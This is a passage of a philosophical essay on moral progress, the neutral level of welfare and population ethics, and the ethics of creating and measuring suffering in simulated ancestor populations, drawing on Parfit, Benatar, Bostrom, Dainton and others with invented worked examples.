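So it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe, although we are confident about each of them.

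The result assumes that the possible mistakes are independent. Evan Williams points out that some exclude each other, since we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Such exclusions raise the chance that we have made at least one mistake, to 75% if no two of the fifteen could be true together. But mistakes can also occur together. Someone who is wrong about the moral importance of animals may therefore be wrong about farming, hunting and experiments. In the extreme case, where we have made either all fifteen mistakes or none, the chance of a catastrophe is only 5%. His list is varied enough to make that extreme unlikely, and he thinks a full list would be much longer, but the 46% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

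Evan Williams concludes that a society in this position should treat moral and intellectual inquiry as urgent and keep enough resources in reserve to change course quickly.

In a 2010 newspaper article, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked which present practices future generations would condemn. He looked for signs shared by past practices that people condemn today. People had usually heard the arguments against such a practice long before it ended. Its defenders tended to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral case for it. Those who benefited avoided thinking about the harm, as people did who wore slave-grown cotton without asking where it came from. His candidates for future condemnation were prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

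These signs are suggestive, but they also fit practices that later generations went on accepting. By 1900, campaigners had been arguing against alcohol for decades. Drinkers appealed to custom and human nature, and few of them cared to think about drunkards' families. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 but repealed the ban thirteen years later, and most people there now see nothing wrong with a glass of beer.

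### Are later standards better?

A forecast of what later generations will condemn matters to us morally only if they are likely to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress, anyone who describes historical changes as improvements seems to need some concept of progress. That concept can easily beg the question. If we measure moral progress by how closely people agree with us, our own era will always come out best, but people in any other era could use the same method to rank theirs best.

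Some improvements do not depend on a change in moral standards. Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) distinguishes narrow moral progress, which involves changes in people's moral attitudes, from wide moral progress, which includes changes such as the fall in child mortality. Parents in 1750 wanted their children to survive, as parents do now. Far more children survive today, partly because of antibiotics. This is an enormous improvement, but it does not show that parents today have better values, and it is no reason to trust modern opinions about cruelty.

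Philosophers have proposed several criteria for judging whether a change in attitudes is progress. In *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) describe the utilitarian criterion, which is whether overall happiness has risen, and Peter Singer's, which is whether people have come to take the interests of more beings into account. They prefer an approach with several measures, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Anaesthesia for newborns counts as progress by all of these criteria. The criteria may conflict on the change from village life to city life, which brought better health but perhaps weaker ties between neighbours. This is one reason some philosophers apply the idea of progress only to particular practices, not to whole societies.

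Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, give another reason for caution. They are wary of any account that defines progress in advance, because people are fallible about what morality requires. A later standard also need not be stricter to be better. Many people once condemned homosexuality, interracial marriage and lending money at interest, and Sauer and colleagues count the end of such condemnation as progress when the condemnation was mistaken. A historian who assumed that people become morally wiser as they find more things intolerable would mistake these changes for moral decline.

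A stricter judgement is not always an insight either, since people may extend a word such as "abuse" to milder acts just because severe ones have become rare. A later standard is more trustworthy when it corrects a mistake that the earlier society could have recognised by its own values. The change in newborn surgery is a clear example. Doctors in 1980 already accepted that patients should not suffer needlessly, and the trials showed that they had been wrong to leave newborns out.

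A similar argument applies to caning, though less clearly. People who accepted the cane in schools would have been appalled if an employer had beaten a clerk for a mistake in the accounts. They could have asked why a child should have less protection than an adult. They would probably have answered that children need the cane to learn how to behave, which is partly a factual claim. If boys behaved just as well without it, its defenders would have had to find another reason for hitting them or stop.

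When religious values change, there may be no such mistake. A villager who thought it shameful to leave her parents for work in the city and a descendant who thinks it shameful to stay home out of duty might agree about all the facts. The fact that the descendant was born later is no reason to prefer her opinion.

### How a realist, a relativist and a subjectivist would answer

A moral realist thinks that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone believes, so a practice that everyone accepted in 1750 may still have been cruel, and one that everyone condemns today may be harmless. She can apply one standard to every era and still reach different verdicts, because the standard takes into account what people could have done. For example, she can excuse the surgeon who operated without an anaesthetic in 1800 and condemn one who does so today. Realism does not imply that the realist's own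 era has found the moral truth, and Evan Williams's realism leads him to worry that his era has not.

An ordinary relativist will say that the caning was cruel by today's standards but not by those of its time, and that there is no further question of which standards are right. He can still say that the doctors were wrong about newborns, because they made a factual mistake about pain. But he can call the abolition of caning progress only by the standards of a particular culture. He also has to decide whose standards count as those of an era. Caned boys may have disagreed with their schoolmasters, and slaves with their owners, so adopting the view of the majority or of those in power may leave out the victims. A follower of Bernard Williams will not judge a truly distant outlook, except to call a society just or unjust, but can judge a 1980s hospital in the usual way.

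A subjectivist about welfare holds that how well a life goes for a person depends on her own attitudes to it. If the village woman truly favoured her life, then it was good for her, and no later standard can change that. But this view is only about welfare, so it doesn't settle whether people treated her cruelly. Her husband would not pay a barber to pull her tooth. Even if she and all her neighbours thought he was entitled to refuse, a subjectivist who is also a realist about morality can accept that her life was good and still say that he was cruel to her. The subjectivist can also condemn the operation on the newborn, who had no opinion about his life as a whole, because the baby would have wanted the pain to stop.

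## Is it wrong to create a hard life that the person living it would welcome?

The village woman was already alive when the traveller asked about her life. Suppose instead that someone could decide whether a life like hers should begin, knowing that she would bury three children and lie awake with a bad tooth, but at forty-five would sincerely call her life good. Parents make a similar decision with far less knowledge. Philosophers have also imagined a creator who runs people's lives on a computer and so could know and control almost everything.

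### The neutral level

A life above the neutral level is good for the person living it, and a life below it is bad for her. Hedonists set this level at the point where pleasure and pain balance over the whole life, and subjectivists set it where the person is neither for nor against her life.

The level can't move between eras, because it is the zero point of welfare, but the conditions that bring a person to that point can change. In one of the invented examples above, the woman's attitude to village life was 6 if she grew up in 1750 and −3 if she grew up today. If welfare depends on such attitudes, the same village gives her a good life in one case and a bad one in the other. A hedonist would agree only if her upbringing changed how the village felt to her. An objective list theorist would count illiteracy against her life in both cases.

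The point that people call neutral on a survey scale may also differ from place to place. In 2022, the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on well-being, described two small surveys in which British respondents put the point at which life stops being worth living at about 2 out of 10, while people in Ghana and Kenya put it below 1. Nobody knows what villagers in 1750 would have answered. They might have thought it a sin to call any life not worth living, and their answers would then have reflected their religion more than their welfare.

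Lives barely above the neutral level matter in population ethics because of an argument in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the value of a population is its total welfare, then a population of ten billion people with excellent lives is worth less than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If each excellent life has a welfare of 100 and each of the other lives has a welfare of 1, the larger population needs just over a trillion people. He noted that a life could be barely worth living because its joys only just outweigh its agonies, or because it is painless but drab.

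The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the conclusion, partly because he thinks many ordinary lives, even comfortable ones in rich countries, are close to neutral. In his view, people whose basic needs are met usually have lives worth living, but their lives are seldom far above neutral, whatever they own. If he is right, the trillion people would live much as we do, and their world would not be so repugnant.

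The research on adaptation gives Tännsjö some support, since people do get used to many comforts. But researchers have also found lasting differences between people in good and bad conditions, and no study has measured how far ordinary lives are from neutral. If Tännsjö is right that they are close to neutral, anyone who plans to create such lives should be worried, because slightly underestimating the pain in them could mean creating bad lives while believing them to be good.

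### When does another life make the world better?

A life can be good for the person living it without its being clear that the world is better for containing her. In 1984, the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed judging such additions against a critical level, *c*. If *w* is each new person's lifetime welfare, and nobody else is affected, then

value of the added lives = Σ (w − c)

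Suppose someone creates 1,000 people whose lives each have a welfare level of 3, on a scale where 0 is neutral for the person. If the critical level is also 0, the addition is worth 1,000 × (3 − 0) = +3,000. If the critical level is 4, it is worth 1,000 × (3 − 4) = −1,000. The people and their lives are the same in both cases, so whether creating them makes the world better depends on the critical level.

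If the higher level is right, a life can be good for the person living it, harm nobody else, and still make the world worse. That claim needs a justification, and one might be that a life is worth adding only if it contains enough of certain goods, such as knowledge or close attachments, and a life at 3 has too little of them. It isn't enough that people today would refuse to live like that, because their refusal may only reflect what they are used to.

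Misreading the scale would be a separate problem. If the 3 came from a survey whose true neutral point was 4, these people would have bad lives, and adding them would make the world worse even if the critical level were the same as the neutral level.

A high critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since no number of lives below it can add value. But it also implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people who are glad to be alive, which hardly anyone believes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 4, adding 100 people with bad lives at −5 has a value of 100 × (−5 − 4) = −900, while adding 1,000 people who are glad to be alive at 3 has a value of 1,000 × (3 − 4) = −1,000.

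Many people would like to say that adding a person with a good life, however good, makes the world neither better nor worse. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and argues that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that adding a certain woman at welfare level 3 would leave the world exactly as good as it was, and so would adding her at level 6. Then the world would be equally good with her at either level. But it would be better with her at 6, because she would be better off and nobody else would be worse off. So at most one level of welfare can be exactly neutral for the world.

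One response is that the worlds with and without her cannot be compared. Broome objects that if a policy harms existing people but also brings new people into existence, the outcome as a whole may no longer be comparable with what came before, and then we can't call the policy worse despite the harm. He concludes that there is a single but vague critical level, which he calls the neutral level for existence, and does not claim to know where it is. He also argues that the value of adding a life does not depend on how well other people live, so the same level applies in 1750 and today.

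The critical level could instead vary between eras, as it does on the average view, where adding a person improves the world only if she is better off than the average person. A life at a welfare level of 3 would improve a village where the average was 2 but worsen a country where the average is 7. Parfit thought this absurd, because if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, a couple would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have a child.

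A level based on what people would accept for themselves has a similar problem. Suppose that in some later century most lives have a welfare of 20, and people set the critical level at 9. They would have to say that the birth of a thousand people with lives at 7 today makes the world 2,000 points worse. Most of us would think their own good fortune had led them to overestimate how good a life must be to be worth adding.

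### Benatar's case against trusting people who are glad to be alive

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar gives three reasons for thinking that nearly everyone overrates their own life. People are optimistic, so they remember good events more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future. They adapt to bad conditions and stop counting them. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook troubles that everyone has. Hunger, tiredness, being too hot or too cold and needing the toilet take up part of every ordinary day, but few people would mention them when asked how their life is going.

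Benatar admits that adaptation and comparison can also make people rate their lives too low. But he thinks they mostly make people rate their lives too high, because people are optimistic to begin with.

Benatar's point about shared troubles fits the village well. The woman did not count bad teeth against her life because most people her age had them, and people today may overlook ageing for the same reason. Adaptation supports him less, because someone whose ache has faded is right to count it for less. He needs cases in which the pain is as bad as ever and only the person's rating of it has changed.

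Benatar's argument also requires that people overrate their lives by a lot. Suppose a woman rates her life at 6 on a scale where 0 is neutral. If she has overrated it by 2, her life is still good, at 4. To show that it is bad, Benatar would have to show that she has overrated it by more than 6. People's reports of their feelings, which don't require them to judge their whole lives, have also been positive on average in most countries, including some where many people were poor. Optimism may inflate these reports too, but nobody has shown that it inflates them enough to hide lives that are mostly bad.

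Benatar also replies that people set the standard itself too low. Most of us think it tragic to die at forty but not at ninety. He suggests that we think so only because hardly anyone lives much past ninety, and that a less parochial judge would find both lives far too short.

This argument depends on a standard from outside the person's own outlook, and even from outside human life. A subjectivist will reject it because, on that view, a life cannot be bad for someone who favours it with full knowledge of the facts. An objective list theorist accepts outside standards, but can still ask why a human life should be measured against one that no human could lead. A life that ends at ninety may be much worse than one of three hundred healthy years and still not be bad.

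Benatar also has an argument that would apply even if people rated their lives correctly:

1. The presence of pain is bad, and the presence of pleasure is good.
2. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy that good.
3. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.
4. So never existing has an advantage over existing, because it avoids pain, and it has no disadvantage, because nobody misses the pleasure.

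Benatar accepts that his argument would make it a harm to create even someone whose only suffering was a single pinprick. Critics usually attack the second or third step. If the absence of pleasure isn't bad when nobody exists to miss it, it is hard to see why the absence of pain should be good when nobody exists to be spared it. Still, many people think we have a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one, and Benatar's asymmetry is one way to explain this.

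Even someone who rejects these arguments can use Benatar's distinction between a life worth continuing and a life worth starting. By forty-five, the woman had four living children and plans for them, which gave her strong reasons to want to go on living. Before she existed, she had no plans to lose and nobody who needed her. Her answer to the traveller is therefore better evidence that her life was worth continuing than that it was worth starting.

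### Would it be wrong to simulate the past?

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of past people, detailed enough that the simulated people would be conscious if minds can run on computers. Bostrom (2001) made the idea well known in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, which argues that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run many such simulations, almost no civilisation that could run them will want to, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom roughly estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a tiny fraction of a second. A civilisation with such a computer could therefore repeat the village woman's toothache a huge number of times using very little computing time.

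Bostrom considered the possibility that advanced civilisations might not run ancestor simulations because they all come to see the suffering of the people inside as making it wrong. He answered that creating humanity does not seem clearly wrong by present-day standards, and that people tend to see great ethical value in its existence. He added that moral agreement alone would not prevent such simulations, because a civilisation would also have to stop every member who had the means and the desire from running them.

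Bostrom offers this argument as a reply to a prediction, not as a full moral defence. It relies on how people now feel about their own species, and a later civilisation might not feel the same way. People can also be glad that humanity exists without thinking its history should happen again, let alone a million times.

In the draft paper *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) goes further and asks whether it might even be immoral for someone with the means not to create the people in an ancestor simulation. He agrees that it would be abhorrent to simulate a world whose inhabitants knew only pointless torment. But he argues that human history has contained immense happiness as well as immense misery, that most people are on balance glad to have existed, and that the people in an ancestor simulation would feel the same about their lives.

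His argument is about most people, but an accurate simulation would also have to include the rest. Suppose that the 1,000 lives at 3 are really an average of 900 lives at 4 and 100 lives at −6. The total is still 3,600 − 600 = +3,000, but 100 people now have lives that are bad for them, and the other 900 cannot be glad on their behalf. The simulation would also have to include the many children who died, often in pain, most of whom could never say whether they were glad to have lived.

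Dainton also considers whether simulated lives are worth less than real ones. Nozick's experience machine seems to show that they are, but Dainton points out that everything in the machine happens according to a program, while people in the simulations he has in mind make their own decisions and meet other people who are just as real as they are. He sees no reason why such a life should be worth much less merely because the tables and trees are not made of matter. Even a somewhat less valuable life could still be worth living.

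Dainton takes deception more seriously. Whoever runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people, for what seems to them like thousands of years, about what kind of world they live in. He contrasts this with someone in the twenty-second century who chooses to spend a weekend believing he lives in the Napoleonic wars, and who therefore deceives only himself, and only briefly. Dainton thinks future simulators might decide that the deception was wrong but that the gift of existence outweighed it, though he does not claim they would be right.

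Some purposes would require deceiving the people in the simulation. The legal scholar Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, thinks that a future society will very probably want to make realistic simulations of the past and will be able to overcome the ethical and legal obstacles. In a message to an academic mailing list, *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006), he listed the likely purposes as nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of artificial intelligence and keeping a backup of civilisation in dangerous times. The blog post *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* (2006) quotes him as saying that if the inhabitants knew they were in a simulation, their behaviour "would not be genuine", which would make the simulation useless.

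In clinical research, scientists may sometimes mislead volunteers about the purpose of a study, but they normally have to get consent, keep the risks low and tell the volunteers the truth afterwards. The village woman could not have consented to exist, and nobody would ever tell her the truth. Parents don't get their children's consent to exist either, but they don't usually have a child to find out how it will cope with losing its own children.

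Jenkins also expects simulators to shut down each simulation around the time its inhabitants could start running their own, which he put at 2050. If life is good for the people inside, the shutdown would deprive everyone then alive of the rest of their lives. A researcher who defends the simulation by saying that their lives are worth living has therefore also given a reason not to end them.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) describes creating emulated people on an isolated computer purely because a typical human life is good in itself. Nobody outside watches them or learns anything from them, so the objection that the creator is using people doesn't apply. Since a solitary person might be miserable, the computer could run a whole community for many generations. The critical level matters even more in this case, because no other benefit would offset a mistake about it. A thousand runs of the 1,000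 lives at 3 would add 3 million points of value if the level is 0, and subtract 1 million if it is 4.

### Could a society without suffering bring it back?

David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, has long argued that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. On his website, HedWeb, he replies to the objection that our descendants might bring suffering back by simulating their ancestors. He doubts that simulated people would be conscious, but sets this aside to ask why anyone would want to create them.

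He thinks that "running an ancestor simulation" sounds acceptable only because the phrase doesn't mention that this means recreating Auschwitz, slavery, child abuse and the burning of witches, possibly many times over. He adds that "one wouldn't choose to recreate one's last toothache", let alone everyone's.

A defender of simulation could answer that Pearce's description leaves a lot out too. The same choice would recreate every childhood friendship and every village wedding, and people who get a toothache don't usually wish they had never been born. Pearce considers this reply on HedWeb and grants that most people strongly value life, but has a good answer. Unless computing power is infinite, every simulation takes resources from another, so beings who could fill the same computer with far happier people would have no good reason to choose us. Pearce also suspects that our approval of life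 is partly a heritable bias in favour of things as they are.

In *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, Lyons (2013) similarly concludes that a society committed to ending all unwanted and unnecessary suffering would be morally bound not to simulate our era, because an accurate copy would have to include its wars, bigotry and torture. He then asks whether such a society would also have to create vast numbers of simulated people with long and blissful lives.

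The second duty does not follow from the first. Someone can think it is wrong to cause suffering without thinking that as many happy people as possible ought to exist. The second duty follows only if we add that new good lives make the world better, as the critical-level formula implies for lives above *c*, and that people must always do what makes the world best.

People who had never felt pain might also misjudge how the village woman felt about her life, for example by assuming that a single night of toothache spoils everything around it. Her testimony might persuade them that her life was worth living. But it would give them no reason to include the toothache if they could create her without it.

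*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that a benevolent creator might avoid the problem by simulating the past but switching off people's experience during periods of intense pain. The village woman would then toss and turn at night without feeling anything. If she woke with the usual memories, she would tell the traveller the same thing as before, and neither would know that she had never felt the worst of the pain.

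This would spare her a great deal, though she would still have painful memories and dread the next bad night. Grief is harder to switch off, because a bereavement can affect every waking hour for years, and a simulation without those years would leave out much of her life. The same work warns that if benevolent creators refuse to simulate human suffering, the simulations that do exist will mostly belong to creators who are indifferent or cruel.

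### What a creator owes

Historians judge the people of 1750 by what they could have done, so they can blame the landlord for keeping his barn shut, but they can't blame anyone for the lack of painless fillings. In a simulated 1750, the landlord is just as guilty, and the village barber still isn't to blame, but the simulation's creator could have filled the tooth or designed a world in which teeth don't decay. Dainton makes a related point about the question of why God allows so much pointless suffering from natural causes. If we live in a simulation, the person who chose its settings may be responsible for disease and earthquakes, rather than God.

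A bystander may have a duty to help people in trouble when he can do so at little cost to himself. A creator seems to owe more, because without him nobody would be in trouble. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that if we made artificial beings with minds like ours, we would owe them more than we owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and for much of what they were like, to a greater degree than parents are for their children.

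The people's gratitude would not cancel this responsibility. In a 1999 paper, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars, from a plane onto an island because he has no other way to give them away. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man may be glad overall, but Shiffrin thinks he is still owed an apology and some compensation. Injuring people without their consent is usually permissible if it saves them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks someone's arm while pulling him from a wreck, but it is much harder to justify if it only gives them something extra. Since nobody suffers by not being created, Shiffrin thinks creating people is more like dropping the gold.

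If this is right, parents owe something to their children for the hardships of life, even when the children are glad to be alive. Shiffrin doesn't conclude that all parents act wrongly. Parents can also make up for much of the hardship by looking after their children for years. But the creator of an ancestor simulation would have to stay out of sight, because helping his people would spoil the history he wants to study.

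The choice of critical level also matters less than it first seemed, given the creator's options. Suppose he can create either 1,000 people at welfare level 3 or 1,000 people at level 6.

| What he creates | Value if the critical level is 0 | Value if the critical level is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 people at 3 | +3,000 | −1,000 |
| 1,000 people at 6 | +6,000 | +2,000 |

The critical level determines whether creating the harder lives is better than creating no one. But the better lives rank first in both columns, so a creator who could have made them can't defend making the harder ones just by showing that the critical level is low.

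### The people who would not otherwise have existed

The creator might reply that he has wronged nobody. If he had designed a gentler world, different people would have lived in it, and the village woman would never have existed. She is glad to exist, so he might argue that she has no grounds for complaint.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In Parfit's standard example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The actual child has a life worth living and cannot say that waiting would have been better for him. Yet most people think she had a strong reason to wait. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would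 have been. On this principle, the creator has made the worse choice even if none of his people has a complaint.

Another response is that creating someone can be wrong because of the creator's purpose. In a 1982 paper, Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 from a rich man to have a child who will be his slave. The child's life will be worth living, and the child would not exist without the deal. Kavka thought the deal clearly wrong, and suggested a principle against creating people merely as a means. This principle would rule out creating the village woman just to see how she bore her losses, but not creating her because her creator thought her life worth having.

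The non-identity reply is strongest when the creator changes something early in the simulated history. If he prevents a famine in 1600, people will marry at different times and have different children, and by 1750 the village may contain nobody who would otherwise have existed. *very accurate ancestor simulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes to recover the minds of the dead and claims that this can be done ethically. Unlike a historian studying famines, someone who wants to bring back particular people has a reason to stick closely to real history, because a kinder past would produce different people.

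But much of the suffering comes after a person already exists. In 1972, the philosopher Robert Adams argued that God would not have to create the best possible world. God could create a less excellent one without wronging anyone in it if none of its creatures would have existed in the best world, none had a life so miserable that never existing would have been better for it, and each was at least as happy as it would have been in any other world where it could have existed. Adams meant these conditions to show how much freedom a good creator has, but a faithful simulation of the eighteenth century fails at least the last of them.

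The woman's tooth went bad when she was thirty-nine. The creator could have kept it sound without changing her parents, her childhood or any of the seven times she gave birth. She would have been the same woman, with the same children, but the tooth would not have kept her awake.

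## Which measure of suffering should govern judgements about a simulated population?

A creator who wants to treat the people in his simulation decently has to find out how much they suffer. Nobody knows whether minds can run on computers, so everything that follows depends on the assumption that the simulated people are conscious.

An argument made here, not taken from the literature, narrows the choice of measure. Suppose a simulated woman lies awake with toothache, and her night is exactly like one a real woman had in 1750. Her simulators may be horrified if nobody in their society has had toothache for centuries. But their higher standards affect only what they owe her, because their horror doesn't reach her mind and so can't make her night any worse than the real woman's was.

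The argument assumes that the same pain matters equally wherever it occurs. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) quote a similar principle from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, even when one has a brain and the other runs on a chip. A companion principle gives equal status to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. Under these principles, the simulators should not discount the woman's pain because she is simulated, but they still have to find out how bad it is.

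### A village and a city on the same computer

Suppose a simulator recreates a village in 1750 and a present-day city. All the figures are invented. They describe the average adult's week, which has 112 waking hours in both places, and affect is rated from −10 to +10.

| Kind of hour | Affect | Village | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | +4 | 80 | 30 |
| Mildly pleasant | +1 | 20 | 80 |
| In pain that is hard to ignore | −4 | 10 | 2 |
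| In pain that crowds out everything else | −8 | 2 | 0 |

The villagers spend most of their time with people they like. City people have some fun and spend long stretches commuting and doing office work, which they find all right.

The simplest measure is people's own ratings of their lives. Suppose these average 7 out of 10 in both places, so that neither population seems worse off. But the villagers spend six times as many hours in pain, and they may have left the pain out of their ratings because everyone they know has it too.

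Ratings also depend on memory, and remembered pain is not the sum of the pain felt each minute. In a 2003 trial, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients had a longer examination but remembered it as less unpleasant than the other patients did, rating it 4.4 out of 10 rather than 4.9. A simulator could therefore improve its population's ratings by making each bad night end gently.

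He could also try to convert the ratings to a common scale. For example, he could copy some villagers with all their memories, let the copies live in the city for a year, and ask them to place both lives on one ladder. This would apply Prati and Senik's method of using remembered satisfaction to a move between places. Suppose the copies think the worst possible life is the same on both ladders, but put the best life that villagers can imagine at only 6 on the city ladder. A step on the village ladder is then worth 0.6 of a city step:

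village rating on the city ladder = 0.6 × 7 = 4.2

The city now leads by 7 to 4.2. But this result depends on the copies' memories, and 4.2 would be too low if a year in the city had made them harder to please. The simulator could instead use calibration questions, which Prati and Senik attribute to the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues. These measure differences in how people use a scale, but not in how they feel.

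### Adding up feelings and counting hours of pain

Kahneman proposed in 1999 that researchers should not ask people to sum up their own lives at all. People would report only how they felt at each moment, and the researcher would do the adding. He called the result "objective happiness", because the rule for combining the moments is objective even though the feelings are not:

total = Σ (affect × hours)

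The village scores 80 × 4 + 20 × 1 − 10 × 4 − 2 × 8 = 284 points a week. The city scores 30 × 4 + 80 × 1 − 2 × 4 = 192. So the village has the higher affect score, although it has more pain and a lower rating on the common scale.

Real people's ratings of their lives can also diverge from their feelings. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022), Kahneman and Deaton found in 2010 that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, while their positive feelings levelled off at a household income of around $65,000. In 2023, Kahneman and two other psychologists revised this finding, concluding that most people's feelings keep improving as income rises. The gap between the two measures is therefore smaller than it once seemed.

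Adding up affect requires a scale with a true zero and even steps, so that an hour at −8 is exactly as bad as two hours at −4. If each of the villagers' two worst hours should count as worse than −54, rather than as −8, the city would come out ahead. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to think that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal or mating has as much at stake per second. A scale that runs equally far in both directions could hide this difference in intensity.

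The result also depends on how long people live. If every week were like this one, and villagers died at 60 but city people lived to 89, the city would have a slightly higher lifetime total, although its average week would still be worse.

A computer can run a simulated mind faster than a brain runs. At a thousand times normal speed, the woman's eight-hour night would take about 29 seconds of real time. Shulman and Bostrom argue that gains in welfare should be measured by the time a mind experiences. The same reasoning applies to pain, so she has had eight hours of toothache.

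The number of people matters too. If the city had ten thousand inhabitants and the village one thousand, total affect would be far higher in the city, even though the average villager feels better. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh human beings. Each digital mind might benefit more than a human does from the same resources, or there might be more of them. A simulator also has to separate individual welfare from population size, and compare averages if he wants to know where people live better.

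The Welfare Footprint method leaves pleasure out and counts only time in pain. Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim developed it for farmed animals, which cannot rate anything. They grade pain, including fear and other distress, by how far it disrupts what the animal is doing. Annoying pain is easy to ignore most of the time. Hurtful pain gets in the way of ordinary activities, disabling pain prevents nearly all of them, and excruciating pain is unbearable even for a short time. For each cause of pain and each grade, they estimate

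hours = share affected × hours of pain each × share of those hours at that grade

Suppose half the villagers have a bad tooth that hurts for 16 hours a week, and the pain is disabling for a quarter of that time and hurtful for the rest. The average villager then has 0.5 × 16 × 0.25 = 2 hours of disabling pain a week and 0.5 × 16 × 0.75 = 6 hours of hurtful pain. Sore backs and other complaints add 4 hurtful hours, which brings the total to 12 hours of pain. The average city resident has 2 hours, all hurtful.

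The method keeps the grades separate because nobody knows how many hurtful hours are as bad as one excruciating hour. This avoids false precision, but it gives no overall ranking when one place has more mild pain and the other more severe pain. Judging pain by how much it disrupts activity can also be misleading in people. A villager with a toothache still has to milk the cow, while an office worker in the same pain can go home to bed, so the villager's pain would seem milder. The method also leaves out pleasure, so an empty village would get the best possible score.

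### Opportunities, and judges who know both lives

Sen and Nussbaum would assess the two places by what people there can do and be. To put a number on this, someone has to choose a list of capabilities and a threshold for each. Suppose the average villager reaches the threshold on 4 of 10 items and the average city-dweller on 8.

The best-known statistic inspired by this approach is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. It scores each part by where a country falls between a fixed minimum and maximum. For life expectancy these are 20 and 85 years, so a country at 52.5 years scores one half. Prati and Senik cite research finding that many countries' scores rose significantly over the long term without their people becoming happier.

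A list of capabilities made for human beings may also fit a simulation badly. Nobody inside can leave or find out what kind of world it is, so villagers and city people lack those capabilities equally. On most lists, a night of toothache matters only if it stops the sufferer from doing something.

John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the better pleasure. A simulator could apply this test to whole lives by giving one mind the memories of both a villager and a city-dweller.

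The economist John Harsanyi went further by having the judge imagine being each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, describes this using "histories", each of which pairs a person with an outcome. The judge ranks the histories, and her choices between gambles determine their scores. For example, she might find living as the village woman exactly as attractive as a 45% chance of the best life on offer and a 55% chance of the worst. Village life then scores 0.45. If she finds city life as attractive as a gamble with a 55% chance of the best life, it scores 0.55.

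Harsanyi also assumed that all judges would rank the histories the same way. Adler rejects this and identifies two further flaws. First, some people have features that the judge could not acquire without ceasing to be who she is, so she cannot fully put herself in their place. If being born in a certain century is such a feature, no city-dweller can truly imagine being the village woman. Second, a judge may prefer a history for reasons unrelated to welfare. She might choose the villager's life because the villager nursed plague victims, even though doing so made the villager's life worse.

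Adler would use sympathy instead of empathy. His judge cares about the villager and asks what is good for her, without pretending to be her. Different sympathetic judges may disagree, and Adler's framework can leave some pairs of lives unranked.

People's answers to such questions may also depend on what they expect others to think. In *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues with his colleague Robin Hanson about whether people's reports of happiness or their stated choices between eras are more biased. Hanson thinks we look happy partly to show the people around us that we value their company. Caplan replies that social pressure affects our choices even more, since few people would approve of someone who would rather have been born in 1950 than in 1990.

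The last candidate is the simulators' own standard. They would place each life on their own ladder, and might put the village at 1 and the city at 2. If they later raised their standards, both lives could fall to 0 while everyone inside felt exactly as before. The simulators can use this measure to judge how far these lives fall short of the ones they could have provided, but not how much anyone suffers.

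| Measure | Village | City | Who is better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Rating on the city ladder | 4.2 | 7 | City |
| Affect, points per week | 284 | 192 | Village |
| Hours in pain per week | 12 | 2 | City |
| Capabilities, out of 10 | 4 | 8 | City |
| Judge who knows both lives | 0.45 | 0.55 | City, narrowly |
| Simulators' ladder | 1 | 2 | City |

The city does better on five of the seven measures, but the simulator can't decide between the city and the village by counting measures, because some of them overlap and someone who favoured the village could add three more measures of affect.

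### Which disagreements could more evidence settle?

It is a factual question whether a villager's 7 stands for as much satisfaction as a city-dweller's, and so is whether an hour that both would rate −4 feels equally bad to them. Simulators could investigate these questions much better than historians can. They could interrupt people at any moment to ask how they felt, compare the activity of their simulated brains, or run the same evening with and without the toothache. Each run with the toothache would cause the pain again, though, which is an ethical objection to this kind of research.

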